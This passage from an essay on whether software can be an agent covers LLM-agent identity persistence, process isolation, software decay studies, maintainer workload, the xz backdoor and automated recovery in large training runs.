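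An agent built on a language model has more parts. Perrier and Bennett (2026) point out in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* that the model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. Surrounding software, called a *scaffold*, has to supply anything meant to last. They describe the scaffold's state with four items: the text the model is currently processing, a memory store, a set of on-off policy settings, and any documents the scaffold has retrieved.

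Perrier and Bennett argue that storing an agent's identity is not enough for that identity to persist. Suppose an assistant's name, role and privacy rule are each in the model's text at some point during every task, but never all at the same time. Perrier and Bennett score such an agent on two measures. Weak persistence is the share of periods in which every part of the identity is active at some step, and strong persistence is the share in which all the parts are active at the same step. This assistant scores 1 on the weak measure and 0 on the strong one. It could correctly answer questions about each part of its identity, yet never choose an action with all three in effect.

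*Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes one such agent, *Ada*, whose identity is largely separate from the model's weights. Ada runs on one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, whose weights Ada's developers did not change. Instead, software inserts a description of Ada into every session, repeats one fixed sentence at every call, and retrieves memories of earlier sessions. The design does not depend on a particular model, so Ada could in principle move to another one, much as Nesov suggests an agent might.

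Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied what happens when the scaffold stops supplying an assistant's description. In February 2026 Paul, an always-on personal assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as someone else and claimed that it could not message its user. The scaffold had been sending Paul's description when a session started but not when it resumed, although the conversation history was still there.

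Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault on the same model. Each session ran 1 to 15 automated check-ins before a human greeting. With the description present on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. With the description present only on the first turn, 37 of 40 failed in at least one of the ways Fraile Navarro looked for, such as treating Paul as a third party. Restoring the description just before the greeting prevented the problem in all 10 sessions tested. Even without the description, none of 20 sessions treated Paul as someone else when a conversation full of references to Paul's persona came just before the description was dropped.

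The loss could also be hard to notice. After the user contradicted them, 13 of the 37 affected agents went back to normal conversation. In a separate test, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had recovered this way whom the user was talking to. Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents in the comparison group, which had kept the description. These counts use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar result. The experiments cover one model, so the rates may not apply to others.

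Whether this fault was inside Paul depends on what counts as part of Paul. If Paul is the model and its conversation, an input failed to arrive. If Paul also includes the scaffold, the fault was an internal defect.

### One process in Critch's terms

A single process on a Unix-like system is a much simpler case. It deals with the outside world by making *system calls*, which are requests to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. The shop's process makes one when it wants to read an order from the network, for example. In Critch's terms:

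- V, the viscera, is the process's private memory, along with the values it holds in the processor while it runs.
- A, the active boundary, is the system calls it makes, including the details of each request.
- P, the passive boundary, is what comes back: a result, and any data that the kernel copies into the process's memory.
- E, the environment, is everything else, including the disk, the network, the engineers, other processes and the kernel.

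If this separation were perfect, a new order on the network would affect the process only once the kernel had delivered it.

The mapping depends on how one counts time steps. A computer runs many processes by switching between them, and a process's memory does not change while it waits for its turn. Whether the memory changes in the next millisecond therefore depends on the kernel's schedule, which is part of E. If one counts steps by the clock, there is some infiltration even on a flawless computer. One can avoid this by counting only the steps in which the process runs, or by treating the kernel's signal to run as part of P.

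The region of the memory chips that V occupies can also change, and V can share it with another process. When a Linux process creates a copy of itself, both processes at first use the same physical memory, according to course notes from Binghamton University. The kernel makes a private copy of part of that memory only when one of the processes changes it. Until then, the two interiors function separately but consist of the same physical bits. A boundary around the process therefore has to follow the kernel's records of which memory belongs to which process, and those records are in E.

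### How the processor and the kernel enforce the boundary

The processor and the kernel keep processes apart together. Teachers often explain how with xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses in its courses, and RISC-V, a processor design. The sequence is roughly this:

1. The processor starts in its most privileged mode. In xv6, start-up code runs there briefly and then switches to *supervisor mode*, where the kernel can still use privileged instructions, such as those that control memory. Ordinary programs run in *user mode*, where these instructions are off limits.
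2. The kernel gives each process a *page table*, which translates the addresses the process uses into locations in physical memory. If a location isn't in the table, the process has no address that leads to it.
3. The kernel switches the processor to user mode and lets the process run.
4. Each time the process uses an address, a part of the hardware called the memory management unit looks up the translation. Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables* adds that each page of memory also carries permissions. If the lookup fails, control passes to the kernel, which works out whether the access is legal. The kernel may then supply the missing memory or end the process.
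5. If the process tries to use a privileged instruction, for example to change its own page table, the processor doesn't execute it. According to the textbook section *2.2 User mode, supervisor mode, and system calls*, it switches to supervisor mode instead, and the kernel takes over.
6. To make a system call, the process puts the number of the request and its details in agreed places and executes a special instruction. This hands control to the kernel. Lecture notes from the University of San Francisco (2026) stress that the kernel can't rely on anything the process passes to it, least of all memory addresses, because the process might pass an address that it has no right to use. The kernel checks the request, copies data in or out, and returns control to the process at the following instruction.
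7. A timer regularly interrupts the process and returns control to the kernel, so even a program stuck in an endless loop can't keep the processor to itself.

The kernel enforces a process's boundary without any help from the process. A badly written program gets the same protection as a carefully written one, and neither could keep other processes out of its memory if the kernel stopped doing so. The textbook section *2.5 Process overview* describes the process as an illusion, created by the kernel, that a program has a machine of its own. A process can still corrupt its own memory and make mistaken requests.

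This partly supports edbs, since the protection comes from outside the program. But from moment to moment, a kernel and a processor provide it without needing a person present. People are involved over longer periods, because they designed both and have to correct their faults. If the kernel counted as part of the program, the program would protect some of its internal divisions by itself. But every other process on the machine relies on the same kernel, so the agent would be closer to a whole computer than to any one program.

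### What crosses outside the channels

Some influence gets past these protections, most commonly through administrator access. On a typical Unix-like system, an administrator can attach a debugging tool to a running process and read or overwrite its memory. Reading the memory is exfiltration, because information about V reaches the outside without passing through A, and overwriting it is infiltration. An administrator can also end a process with a signal that the process cannot handle or block. These powers are part of the design, and people use them to find faults and stop misbehaving programs.

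Memory errors are accidental. A memory chip stores bits as small electrical charges, and a stray particle or a failing component can change a bit. Some computers store extra check bits that let the hardware correct the most common errors and detect some others. A processor can also produce a wrong result without any sign of a fault, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. Both kinds of error also count as infiltration if their cause lies outside the process.

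Hardware flaws can let one process disturb or observe another. In memory chips with a flaw called Rowhammer, a program that repeatedly reads the same row of cells can flip bits in neighboring rows, which may belong to a different process. Another flaw, Meltdown, affected processors that carried out some instructions before they had finished checking permissions. The processor discarded the forbidden result but left traces that a process could detect by timing its own memory accesses. From these traces, the process could work out the contents of memory it had no permission to read. This was exfiltration from the observed system and infiltration into the observing process.

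The Linux developers responded to Meltdown with kernel page-table isolation. According to lecture slides by Kim (2026), the kernel gets a separate page table, and the table that a process uses keeps only the minimum needed for system calls, page faults and interrupts. This is a good example of what edbs has in mind, because people closed a hole in the boundary around millions of processes without changing the programs inside.

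### The size of a leak in bits

A small example shows how Critch's measure applies to such errors. Suppose a process has a single bit of memory, V, which it is supposed to keep unchanged. A bit outside the process, E, is 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, regardless of its earlier values. E flips V with probability q when E is 1 and has no effect otherwise. The process makes no system calls and receives no data, so A and P drop out of the formula, and infiltration per step is I(V′; E | V).

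This is the uncertainty about V′ for someone who knows V, minus the uncertainty that remains once that person also knows E. *Binary entropy* measures the uncertainty about whether an event with probability p will happen:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the event is certain or impossible, and 1 bit when the chances are even. Someone who knows only V expects a flip with probability q/2, because E is 1 half the time, so the uncertainty is H(q/2). Someone who also knows E is certain that there will be no flip when E is 0, and has uncertainty H(q) when E is 1. On average that leaves H(q)/2. Therefore:

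Infiltration per step = H(q/2) − H(q)/2

If q = 0, the outside bit has no effect, and infiltration is 0. If q = 1, the stored bit flips exactly when E is 1, so anyone who watches it learns E, and infiltration is 1 bit. If q = 0.01, then H(0.005) is about 0.0454 and H(0.01)/2 is about 0.0404, so infiltration is their difference, about 0.005 bits. For small values of q, infiltration is close to q/2 bits, and q/2 is also the probability of a flip at each step. To apply the example to a real computer, one would replace q/2 with the measured rate of errors that have outside causes.

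The number of bits is a poor guide to the harm. One wrong bit in a photograph may change the shade of a single dot, but one wrong bit in a memory address can crash the program. Infiltration also depends on what causes an error. Suppose a weak memory cell flips the stored bit with probability 0.005 at each step, whatever E is. The process loses its data as often as it does when q = 0.01, but infiltration is zero because E doesn't help predict the flips.

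### Harm through the permitted channel

A process can also have a perfect boundary but not last long. Suppose it receives a 0 or a 1 through P at each step, with equal probability. It keeps running if it receives a 0 and exits for good if it receives a 1. Its next state depends only on its present state and the message, so infiltration is exactly zero. But its chance of still running after ten messages is only 1 in 1,024. The leaky process with q = 0.01 has about a 95% chance of getting through ten steps without a flip.

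Real programs fail like this when an input triggers a bug. The shop's process might divide by the number of items in an order, and crash when a customer enters zero. More seriously, an attacker might send more data than the program has room for. A carelessly written program writes the excess over other parts of its own memory, and the process can end up carrying out the attacker's instructions. The kernel has delivered the data correctly, and everything that crossed the boundary came through P. Paul's failure was similar if Paul is the model and its conversation, except that a missing text caused the harm.

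The formal version of Critch's condition (d) admits the process that exits, just as it admits the rock, although the condition seems to exclude this process because its decisions do not perpetuate it. The rule "stay off after receiving a 1" describes the process perfectly while it runs and forever after it stops. To count the exit as a failure, one has to specify which states of the process count as survival, and the flow of information across its boundary does not determine that.

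## Why software stops working when nobody changes it

For most software, survival means continuing to do the job people use it for. Programs often stop doing that job even though nobody has changed their code, which is part of what edbs means by saying that they "tend to break a lot". The three main causes are changes in a program's surroundings, errors that build up during a long run, and changes in what users need.

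The causes also do different kinds of damage. If a library changes, every new process started from the same file may fail. Accumulated errors usually harm only the running process, so a restart removes them. When users' needs change, every process may run perfectly while the service becomes less useful.

### Changes in the surroundings

Suppose the online shop takes payments through a bank's programming interface. If the bank renames one item in the requests it accepts, every payment may fail. The shop's program also depends on *libraries*, collections of code that other people wrote for common tasks, and on an operating system, file formats and hardware. The program may also check a *certificate*, a digital document that proves the identity of the computer at the other end of a connection. Certificates expire on a fixed date. If nobody renews the bank's certificate before then, the shop's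 program will stop connecting to the bank, even though only the date has changed.

*Software decay* happens when a program stops working because something it relies on has changed, even though its own code has not. Programmers often call it "software rot". In *Sustainable software and reproducible research* (2017), Konrad Hinsen, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, calls it "software collapse" instead. He argues that code stops working because its foundations move, as a house collapses in an earthquake, not because it disintegrates. His later article *Dealing With Software Collapse* traces "rot" to the 1983 *Hacker's Dictionary*, where it was a joke among experts who understood what was happening.

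Hinsen divides scientific software into four layers, starting from the bottom:

1. General infrastructure, such as operating systems and compilers, which scientists share with everyone else.
2. Scientific infrastructure, such as NumPy, a library for numerical work that researchers in many fields use.
3. Tools for a single discipline, which its own researchers usually write.
4. Code for a single project, such as the scripts behind one published result.

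Software in each layer depends on all the layers below it, so a change in any of them can break it. For example, fixing a security flaw in an operating system might change how a library has to read files, which breaks a script that uses the library. Hinsen adds that some companies have commercial reasons to keep changing their platforms. The scripts in the top layer are especially vulnerable because almost nobody maintains them once the project is over. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical publisher, describes a similar problem with tablets, which gradually become unusable as their apps and operating systems become incompatible.

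When the bank changes its interface, the harm reaches the shop's process through P, as with the order for zero items, so the boundary does not leak. Libraries are less clear-cut, because a process loads them into its memory and they are part of V while it runs. A new version of a library therefore changes the interior of every later process, even if the shop's engineers have not edited any code.

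### What happens when researchers rerun old code

Several groups of researchers have tested how much published code other people can still run. For *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2021) retrieved 2,109 packages of data and code that scientists had published in Harvard Dataverse, an online archive, between 2010 and July 2020. The packages contained 9,078 files written in R, a programming language for statistics. The researchers ran the files in a clean environment with three versions of R, released in 2015, 2019 and 2020, and counted a file as a success if it ran without an error in at least one version.

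Of the 7,659 files with a result, 952 succeeded, 2,878 failed and 3,829 ran out of time, usually because of a one-hour limit per file. The reported success rate of 25% excludes the files that ran out of time, which were half of the total. Many of those might have finished with more time.

Trisovic and colleagues then cleaned the code automatically, removing file locations that existed only on the author's computer and installing missing libraries. When they repeated the test, the success rate rose to 40%. A script that looks for its data in a folder on the author's laptop would have failed on anyone else's computer on the day of publication, so decay does not explain this part of the failure rate.

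There were also some signs of decay. The 2015 version of R did best with packages from 2016 and 2017, when many researchers were probably using it, and worse with more recent ones. But Trisovic and colleagues found no significant correlation between the version of R and the year of publication. They suggest this may be because every version of R installed the newest libraries by default, so even the old versions did not recreate the original software environment. Hinsen described the same practice in an online discussion of his article, *Why "collapse" (not "rot") is the way to think about software problems*, saying that scientists typically list the libraries they need without a version number, or with a minimum such as "2.3 or higher".

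Most of the other studies concern *Jupyter notebooks*, documents that combine text with short pieces of code, called cells, and store each cell's output. In 2019 Pimentel and colleagues collected about 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and ran about 864,000 of them. Around 24% finished without an error, and 4% produced the same results as the original. Later papers, including *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026), cite both figures.

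These figures depend heavily on how Pimentel and colleagues ran the notebooks. Fewer than one in seven notebooks declared which libraries it needed, so they ran the rest with a standard collection of libraries. One participant in a forum thread named after the study, *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, found it odd that they ran the cells in the order in which the author had last run them, instead of from top to bottom, and said that the study defined "same" quite strictly. A notebook that prints the current time, for example, would fail a strict test because its output changes when it is rerun.

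The success rate was even lower for notebooks behind published research, although their authors presumably wanted others to check them. Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tried to rerun 15,817 notebooks written in Python, a widely used programming language. They managed to install the declared libraries for 10,388. Only 1,203 notebooks (7.6% of those they tried) ran without an error, and 879 (5.6%) gave identical results. Among the notebooks whose libraries installed successfully, about 12% ran without an error.

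Samuel and Mietchen found that notebooks from newer repositories did not generally do better than older ones, which suggests that decay did not cause most of these failures. In their first test, in 2021, 9.5% of the notebooks ran without an error, compared with 7.6% in the second. But the second test included many notebooks that the first did not, so the fall doesn't show that the same notebooks had decayed. Their own software provides clearer evidence of decay, because when they reused it after two years, they had to deal with outdated features, incompatible versions and conflicts between libraries.

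More recent work suggests that many failures have simple causes. Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025), in *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, tested 42,546 notebooks from popular GitHub repositories. About 81.5% failed when run unchanged. They considered some errors, such as bad indentation, unfixable, and classed notebooks as "restorable" if they lacked only an input file, a library or the right order of cells. They put the unfixable share at 21.3%, although the paper describes this in one place as a share of all notebooks and elsewhere implies that it is a share of the failing ones. "Restorable" means only that a repair seems possible. The automatic repairs they tried, which used a language model, completely fixed only a small minority of the failing notebooks.

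Two of their examples show how a notebook can fail without decaying. One notebook stopped at its second cell because the author had not uploaded the data file. All 24 cells ran with an invented file in its place. The other notebook used a function that its text never defined, yet its stored output showed that it had once worked. The author had probably moved or deleted the definition while the process still held the function in memory. That part of the program had existed only in the process, so anyone who downloaded the notebook did not get it.

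Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, tested how much a better software environment would help. They took 443 notebooks from the earlier biomedical collection and built a *container* for each repository. A container is a package that holds a program together with the libraries it needs. They inferred the missing libraries partly from the code. The containers resolved 66.7% of the earlier library-related failures. But in 53.7% of the notebooks, a low share of cells produced output that matched the original, mostly because of other errors and random variation in the results. The containers were built after publication with Python 3.10, and some notebooks were written for Python 2.7, so the experiment doesn't show how well a container from the time of publication would have worked.

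None of these studies measures how fast software decays. To do that, researchers would have to take programs known to work and run them at regular intervals, changing only their environment. The published failure rates measure how often research code fails when someone tries to run it on a different computer without the author's help. They are good evidence that unmaintained code seldom works on a new machine without changes, but much weaker evidence about programs that stay on the same machine, or about phone apps and operating systems, which people maintain all the time.

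### Errors that build up during a long run

A program can also deteriorate while everything around it stays the same. Engineers call this *software aging*. A common cause is a *memory leak*, in which a process repeatedly reserves memory without releasing all of it. If the shop's process leaks one kilobyte with every order, has two gigabytes to spare and handles 20,000 orders a day, it will run out of memory after two million orders, or 100 days. Processes can also leave files open or accumulate rounding errors, and random memory errors can make the deterioration worse.

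In 1995 Yennun Huang and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed a remedy they called *software rejuvenation*. Operators stop a program at a convenient time, before it fails, and restart it from a clean state. They do not need to know what is wrong with it. If the shop restarts its process every week, the leak never becomes a problem.

A well-known example of an accumulated error comes from the Gulf War. On February 25, 1991, a Patriot air defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had been running for about 100 hours. It counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 1/10 to get seconds.

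But 1/10 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form, and the computer kept only the first 23 binary places. It could therefore store only whole multiples of 1/2²³, which is 1/8,388,608. One tenth equals 838,860.8 of these units, and the computer dropped the final 0.8. The error grew as follows:

Error per tenth of a second = 0.8 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

Tenths of a second in 100 hours = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

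Total error = 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels at roughly 1.7 kilometers per second, so it covers almost 600 meters in that time. The radar searched the wrong part of the sky. After one hour of running, the error would have been only about 0.003 seconds.

This happened without any change to the code or the hardware. The fault was there from the first tenth of a second, and the designers had not expected the battery to run for so long without a break. A restart would have reset the count to zero.

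Of the three causes, aging is the easiest to handle without people, because a script can restart a program on a schedule. Restarting does not fix decay, because a program that cannot find a library it needs will fail the same way each time it starts.

### When people need something else

After tax rules change, a payroll program that correctly applies last year's rules can still run without errors, and the hardware and software it depends on can still support it, but nobody can use its results. Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied how large programs develop, thought this happens to all software that serves a real-world activity. He excluded programs whose task can be specified completely in advance, such as sorting a list of numbers, because once correct they stay correct.

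Lehman summarized his observations in a set of laws. The first is that a program used in the real world becomes less and less satisfactory unless people continually adapt it. The second is that these changes make the program more complex unless someone works to prevent it. The first law holds partly because a program changes the activity it serves. Once a program lets a shop sell online, for example, customers start to expect delivery dates and easy returns, which the program doesn't provide. These laws are generalizations from the history of software projects rather than laws in the sense of physics.

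The computer scientist David Parnas described both problems in his 1994 article *Software Aging*, though he used the term differently from Huang and colleagues. For Parnas, a program ages when its owners fail to update it as needs change, and also when people alter it without understanding its design. Each such alteration makes the program harder to understand, so the next change is more likely to introduce a fault.

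Failure caused by users' changing needs is weak evidence for edbs. A program that no longer suits its users still has its boundary and interior, and it may be able to run for years. A horse is no less an agent after its owner buys a tractor, although the owner may stop feeding it. Similarly, a company may turn off a service that nobody wants. A change in people's needs threatens a program's existence mainly if the program already depends on people for other things.

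### Programs that last for decades

Some software lasts much longer than one would expect from the rerun studies. The program inside a washing machine may run for 20 years without an update because it has its own processor, no network connection and libraries that never change. It usually stops only when the hardware wears out. The program is no more adaptable than the shop's and would fail on a different processor, but it lasts because nothing in its surroundings changes in a way that affects it.

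Banks also run very old software, much of it in COBOL, a programming language that dates from 1959. Hinsen cites these programs as proof that stable foundations are possible, and says the banks have been "keeping" them alive. Unlike the washing machine's manufacturer, a bank has to replace its computers and follow new regulations. Its programs keep working because hardware makers ensure that new machines still accept old instructions, and programmers change the code when the rules change.

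The makers of operating systems do similar work for many more programs. The Linux kernel's developers have a rule that a new version must not break programs that worked on the old one. They generally treat any such break as a fault in the kernel, even if the program relied on behavior that nobody had promised. Microsoft has also put much effort into keeping old programs running on new versions of Windows. These efforts work well, but the old program contributes nothing to them. The developers change the code beneath the system calls while keeping the calls themselves the same.

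When the original machine is gone, people can use an *emulator*, a program that imitates it on newer hardware. Someone can play a game from the 1980s on a modern laptop without changing the game. The emulator provides the environment the game needs, but it depends on its own libraries and operating system, and when those change, someone has to adapt it. This still saves a lot of work, because one repair to the emulator can preserve thousands of games.

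Containers and virtual machines apply the same idea to more recent software, letting people preserve a program with the exact libraries it needs. A virtual machine holds a complete operating system, while a container shares the kernel of the computer it runs on. In the *Why "collapse" (not "rot")* discussion, Hinsen accepted that preserving software this way can work for a time, but argued that it eventually fails. Hardware that runs the preserved operating system may become impossible to buy. Users may also need a newer version of one of the libraries, and then they have to unfreeze the program. The Software Sustainability Institute's *Defending your code against dependency problems* warns that developers who include other people's software with their own have more to maintain and can still end up with conflicts.

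In these cases the surroundings either stay the same on their own or stay compatible because people keep them that way. Hinsen compares developers' choices to those of a homeowner in an earthquake zone, who can accept that the house won't last, repair it after each tremor, make it strong enough to withstand the shaking, or build on firmer ground. Developers mostly accept a short life or make repairs, while the long-lived programs above are built on firmer ground. Hinsen knows of no proven technique for making a program robust to changes in its foundations, and says the obstacle is that the interfaces between pieces of software are too rigid.

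Programs can handle some changes that their programmers expected. For example, a shop's program could try a second payment company when the first doesn't respond, or check which version of a library is present and adjust its requests to match. This makes the program somewhat more robust, but if both payment companies change their interfaces in a way the programmer did not foresee, it has no other way to take payments.

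### How organisms respond to change

Software tolerates interruptions far better than most living things do. A program can sit on a disk for 20 years and run again if someone supplies a suitable machine, whereas a person without oxygen dies within minutes. But software is much worse at tolerating small changes in the things it relies on.

One reason for this difference is that the chemistry organisms depend on stays the same, even as climates, food supplies and predators change. Oxygen reacts with iron the same way it did a billion years ago. If the rules of chemistry changed as often as software libraries do, no organism would last long. Part of an organism's apparent robustness therefore comes from its surroundings, as with the washing machine.

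Organisms also change themselves. When the bacterium *E. coli* runs out of glucose but has lactose available, it starts making the enzymes to digest lactose. A person who moves to the mountains produces more red blood cells. These responses resemble the shop's second payment company, because the organism inherits the ability to make them. But the human immune system can also produce antibodies against molecules that no human body has met before, by generating a huge variety of antibodies and multiplying those that fit. Over generations, natural selection can also give a population abilities that none of its earlier members had.

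The parts of an organism also fit together less exactly than the parts of a program. An enzyme can often act on several similar molecules, while a program that calls a function named "average" will fail if the function has been renamed "mean" in the library. Looser connections help organisms tolerate variation but also make them vulnerable to poisons. Carbon monoxide kills because it binds to hemoglobin in place of oxygen, whereas a program that stops when it can't find a function avoids using the wrong one.

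Fragility is therefore relative to a particular change. A fish dies on land, and a Windows program will not run on most phones, but nobody calls the fish a poor agent for that reason. A fair comparison has to consider changes the system could survive by acting differently. For such changes, edbs has a good case against ordinary software. Bacteria that lose one source of food can often switch to another, but a program whose library has changed usually stays broken until someone rewrites part of it or restores the old version.

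## The human work that keeps software running

When a library changes and breaks the online shop's program, the person who repairs it may be one of the shop's own developers, or a stranger who looks after the library in the evenings. The shop also relies on people who have nothing to do with its code. From the top down, the groups are:

- the shop's developers, who correct and adapt its program;
- the maintainers of the libraries it uses, who review changes and publish new versions;
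- operators, who respond to alarms when the service slows down or stops;
- data center technicians, who replace failed machines and parts;
- the staff of the power grid;
- the manufacturers of chips and spare parts.

One could measure how much the shop depends on each group with a *removal test*, which compares how long a system lasts with and without a given source of help. Few companies would try this on a busy service, but accidents, surveys and a few experiments give partial answers.

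### If developers and library maintainers stopped work

If all the shop's developers resigned on a Monday, the shop would still take orders on Tuesday. It would keep doing so until something happened that its program couldn't handle, such as a change to the bank's interface. That might take a week or several years. The studies that reran old code don't show how long is typical, because they moved the code to new machines.

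An incident in 2016 showed what can happen when a widely used library is removed. After a dispute over the name of one of his packages, the programmer Azer Koçulu withdrew all of them from npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download libraries. One of them, left-pad, was a few lines of code that added spaces to the start of a text until it reached a set length. Many large projects used it, often through other libraries, so their developers may never have heard of it. When they tried to build their programs, the builds failed because npm could no longer supply left-pad. The company behind npm restored the missing version within hours and later made it harder to withdraw packages that others depend on.

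Websites that were already running generally kept working because they had their own copies. The removal therefore threatened the next release of a service like the shop much more than the processes serving customers that day.

A maintainer who stops work does less damage at first, since the old versions stay available, but problems come later. *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025), a study of how companies manage the risks of open-source software, quotes an engineer whose team had relied on a tool for labeling data. Its developer graduated, and nobody took over. Eventually, people could install the tool only with an exact list of library versions that the engineer happened to have saved on a personal computer.

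### How few developers a project can lose

*Open-source* software is code that anyone may read, use and change, and it probably makes up much of the shop's program. Researchers use a project's *truck factor* to measure how much it depends on the knowledge of a few developers. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) defines the truck factor as the smallest number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck, or quit, before the project got into serious trouble.

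Researchers estimate a project's truck factor by using its history of changes to work out who knows each file best. They then look for the smallest group of people who are the main authors of at least half of the files. Suppose a project has 100 files, and Ana is the main author of 40 and Ben of 20. Ana alone falls short of half, but together they have 60, so the truck factor is two.

Developers don't always accept these estimates. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) asked developers of popular projects whether losing the people it had identified would cause trouble. Developers of 24 projects (39%) agreed. Of the 27 who disagreed, 21 explained that others could take over. Past departures gave some support to both answers. One project had become almost inactive after losing its only key author, while two others had survived such a loss.

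According to *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), 16% of 1,932 popular projects on GitHub had at some point lost their core developers. New developers replaced them in 128 of these projects, and the other 187 did not recover. A popular project that loses its core developers therefore has about a 41% chance of finding replacements. Obscure projects probably have worse odds.

However, a project can die in this sense while its code still works. The truck factor measures whether anyone is left who could adapt the code, so a low number suggests a risk when the software's surroundings next change, not an immediate failure. Absences can also be temporary. *Myth* (2024), which questions whether losing core developers is as critical as assumed, cites research by Calefato and colleagues on 18 projects. Every core developer took at least one break, and 45% stopped contributing for a year or more, but those who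 left had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back.

Many maintainers are volunteers. The best-known figures on them come from Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers and sells support for their projects. Lippert reports in *Many open source maintainers quit* that at least 60% of maintainers in Tidelift's 2024 survey earned nothing from the work and about 12% could live on it. An earlier survey found that 44% were the only maintainer of their project, according to FOSSlife's *Most Open Source Software Maintainers Are Unpaid*.

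Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. The most common reasons were competing priorities (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%). Surveys like this may overstate the problem, because unhappy maintainers have more reason to answer them. Money alone would probably not solve the problem. The Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* compares Tidelift's results with another survey's and finds that respondents to both ranked motives such as learning and creative work above pay.

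*BurnRiSc* (2026), which looks for signs of burnout in public project records, explains why a volunteer's workload has no natural limit. Users lose nothing by asking for more, and the volunteer has no manager who could reassign some of the work.

### The xz backdoor

In one case, an attacker took advantage of a maintainer's workload. Most Linux systems include XZ Utils, a set of compression tools and a library. Lasse Collin had worked on it since 2005, when it had a different name. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing small, useful improvements. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports no known malicious content in the first of these and concludes that Jia Tan wanted to build trust.

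In 2022 other people, including someone who went by Jigar Kumar, pressured Collin over the project. Collin replied that it was an unpaid hobby and that Jia Tan would have a bigger role in the future. By December, Jia Tan was merging changes alone. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) dates the first release under Jia Tan's control to March 2023. In July Jia Tan changed the settings of an outside testing service so that it examined less of the code. In January 2024 Jia Tan took control of the project's website.

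Version 5.6.0 of xz, released on February 23, 2024, contained a backdoor that Jia Tan had hidden in what looked like test files. It targeted sshd, the program that lets people log in to a Linux machine remotely. sshd doesn't need xz itself, but *Beneath the Mask* (2025) explains that systemd, another common Linux component, depends on the xz library, so the sshd process loaded the library indirectly.

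A programmer named Andres Freund, who did not consider himself a security researcher, discovered the backdoor about a month later. He was investigating why logins used so much processor time, and at first he thought a recent change had simply made them slower. By the time the public warning came at the end of March, a recent release of the Linux distribution Fedora already included compromised versions.

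XZ Utils had been doing well by the standards of the truck-factor research, since its overworked maintainer had found a capable successor and new versions kept coming out. The attack also complicates edbs's picture of people who protect a program's boundary, because maintainers can also change the program's interior. The kernel could not have stopped Jia Tan's code from reading sshd's memory, because the code ran inside the sshd process.

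### Alarms and automatic recovery

Human operators used to handle most alarms by hand, but programs now do much of this work. The monitoring script that restarts the shop's process is a simple example. In 2001 IBM proposed a more ambitious version, named *autonomic computing* after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and digestion without conscious effort. Administrators would set goals, and the system would configure, repair, tune and protect itself. In the usual design, a controller repeatedly monitors the system, analyzes what it finds, plans a response and carries it out. The Kubernetes operators that Foster declined to call agents work much like this, though people still choose the target state.

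The training of large language models provides some of the best public evidence on how well automatic recovery works. Training uses thousands of *GPUs*, processors that can do many calculations at once. The GPUs work in step, so one failure can stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of language models, covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Training was interrupted 466 times, including 47 planned interruptions. Meta attributed 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, 72 to faults in a type of GPU memory and 54 to software bugs. Yet people had to intervene significantly only three times.

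These figures allow a rough estimate of how long the run would have lasted without maintenance. It was interrupted every 2.8 hours on average, so without people or automation it would have stopped within hours. With automation alone, it might have lasted 18 days, the average interval between the three human interventions.

The shop is much smaller, so it should last longer. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours to failure for a job on 1,024 GPUs. If the failure rate is proportional to the number of GPUs, a job on ten of them would run for about a month before its first failure. The shop would probably last even longer, because its servers work independently and the others can serve customers if one fails.

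*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system the Chinese technology company uses to recover automatically when a training job fails. ByteRobust first looks for faulty machines. If it can't find the exact cause quickly, it removes a whole group of suspect machines, including some healthy ones, because searching for longer would leave thousands of GPUs idle. It then brings in spares that have already run self-checks and resumes from a recent saved state. It can also undo the latest code change, in case an engineer's mistake caused the failure. One job that ran for three months on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

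Engineers still changed the software and diagnosed faults. Over three months, 9,582 incidents at ByteDance (17.3% of the total) were deliberate restarts by engineers, mostly to improve the code or try new settings. Engineers also spent more than an hour and a half tracing one communication failure, and needed over eight hours of tests to find GPUs that were silently producing wrong results.

The team that trained Salamandra, another family of language models, automated less. When an error interrupted training, someone had to submit a new job by hand, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), although the cluster's scheduling software could have reduced this work.

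Automatic restarts can also get stuck. *Dalek* describes an agent system that records each message before processing it, so that a crash doesn't lose any work. If a message causes the crash, the system restarts, finds the message unfinished, tries again and crashes again. Having a second machine restart the first doesn't help. Engineers can program the system to set such messages aside, but somebody has to foresee the problem or fix it when it happens.

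edbs's claim that people do most of the protecting is therefore weakest over minutes and hours, when programs handle most of the failures. It is stronger over months, as unusual faults accumulate and the service needs changes that nobody has automated.

### Hardware without technicians

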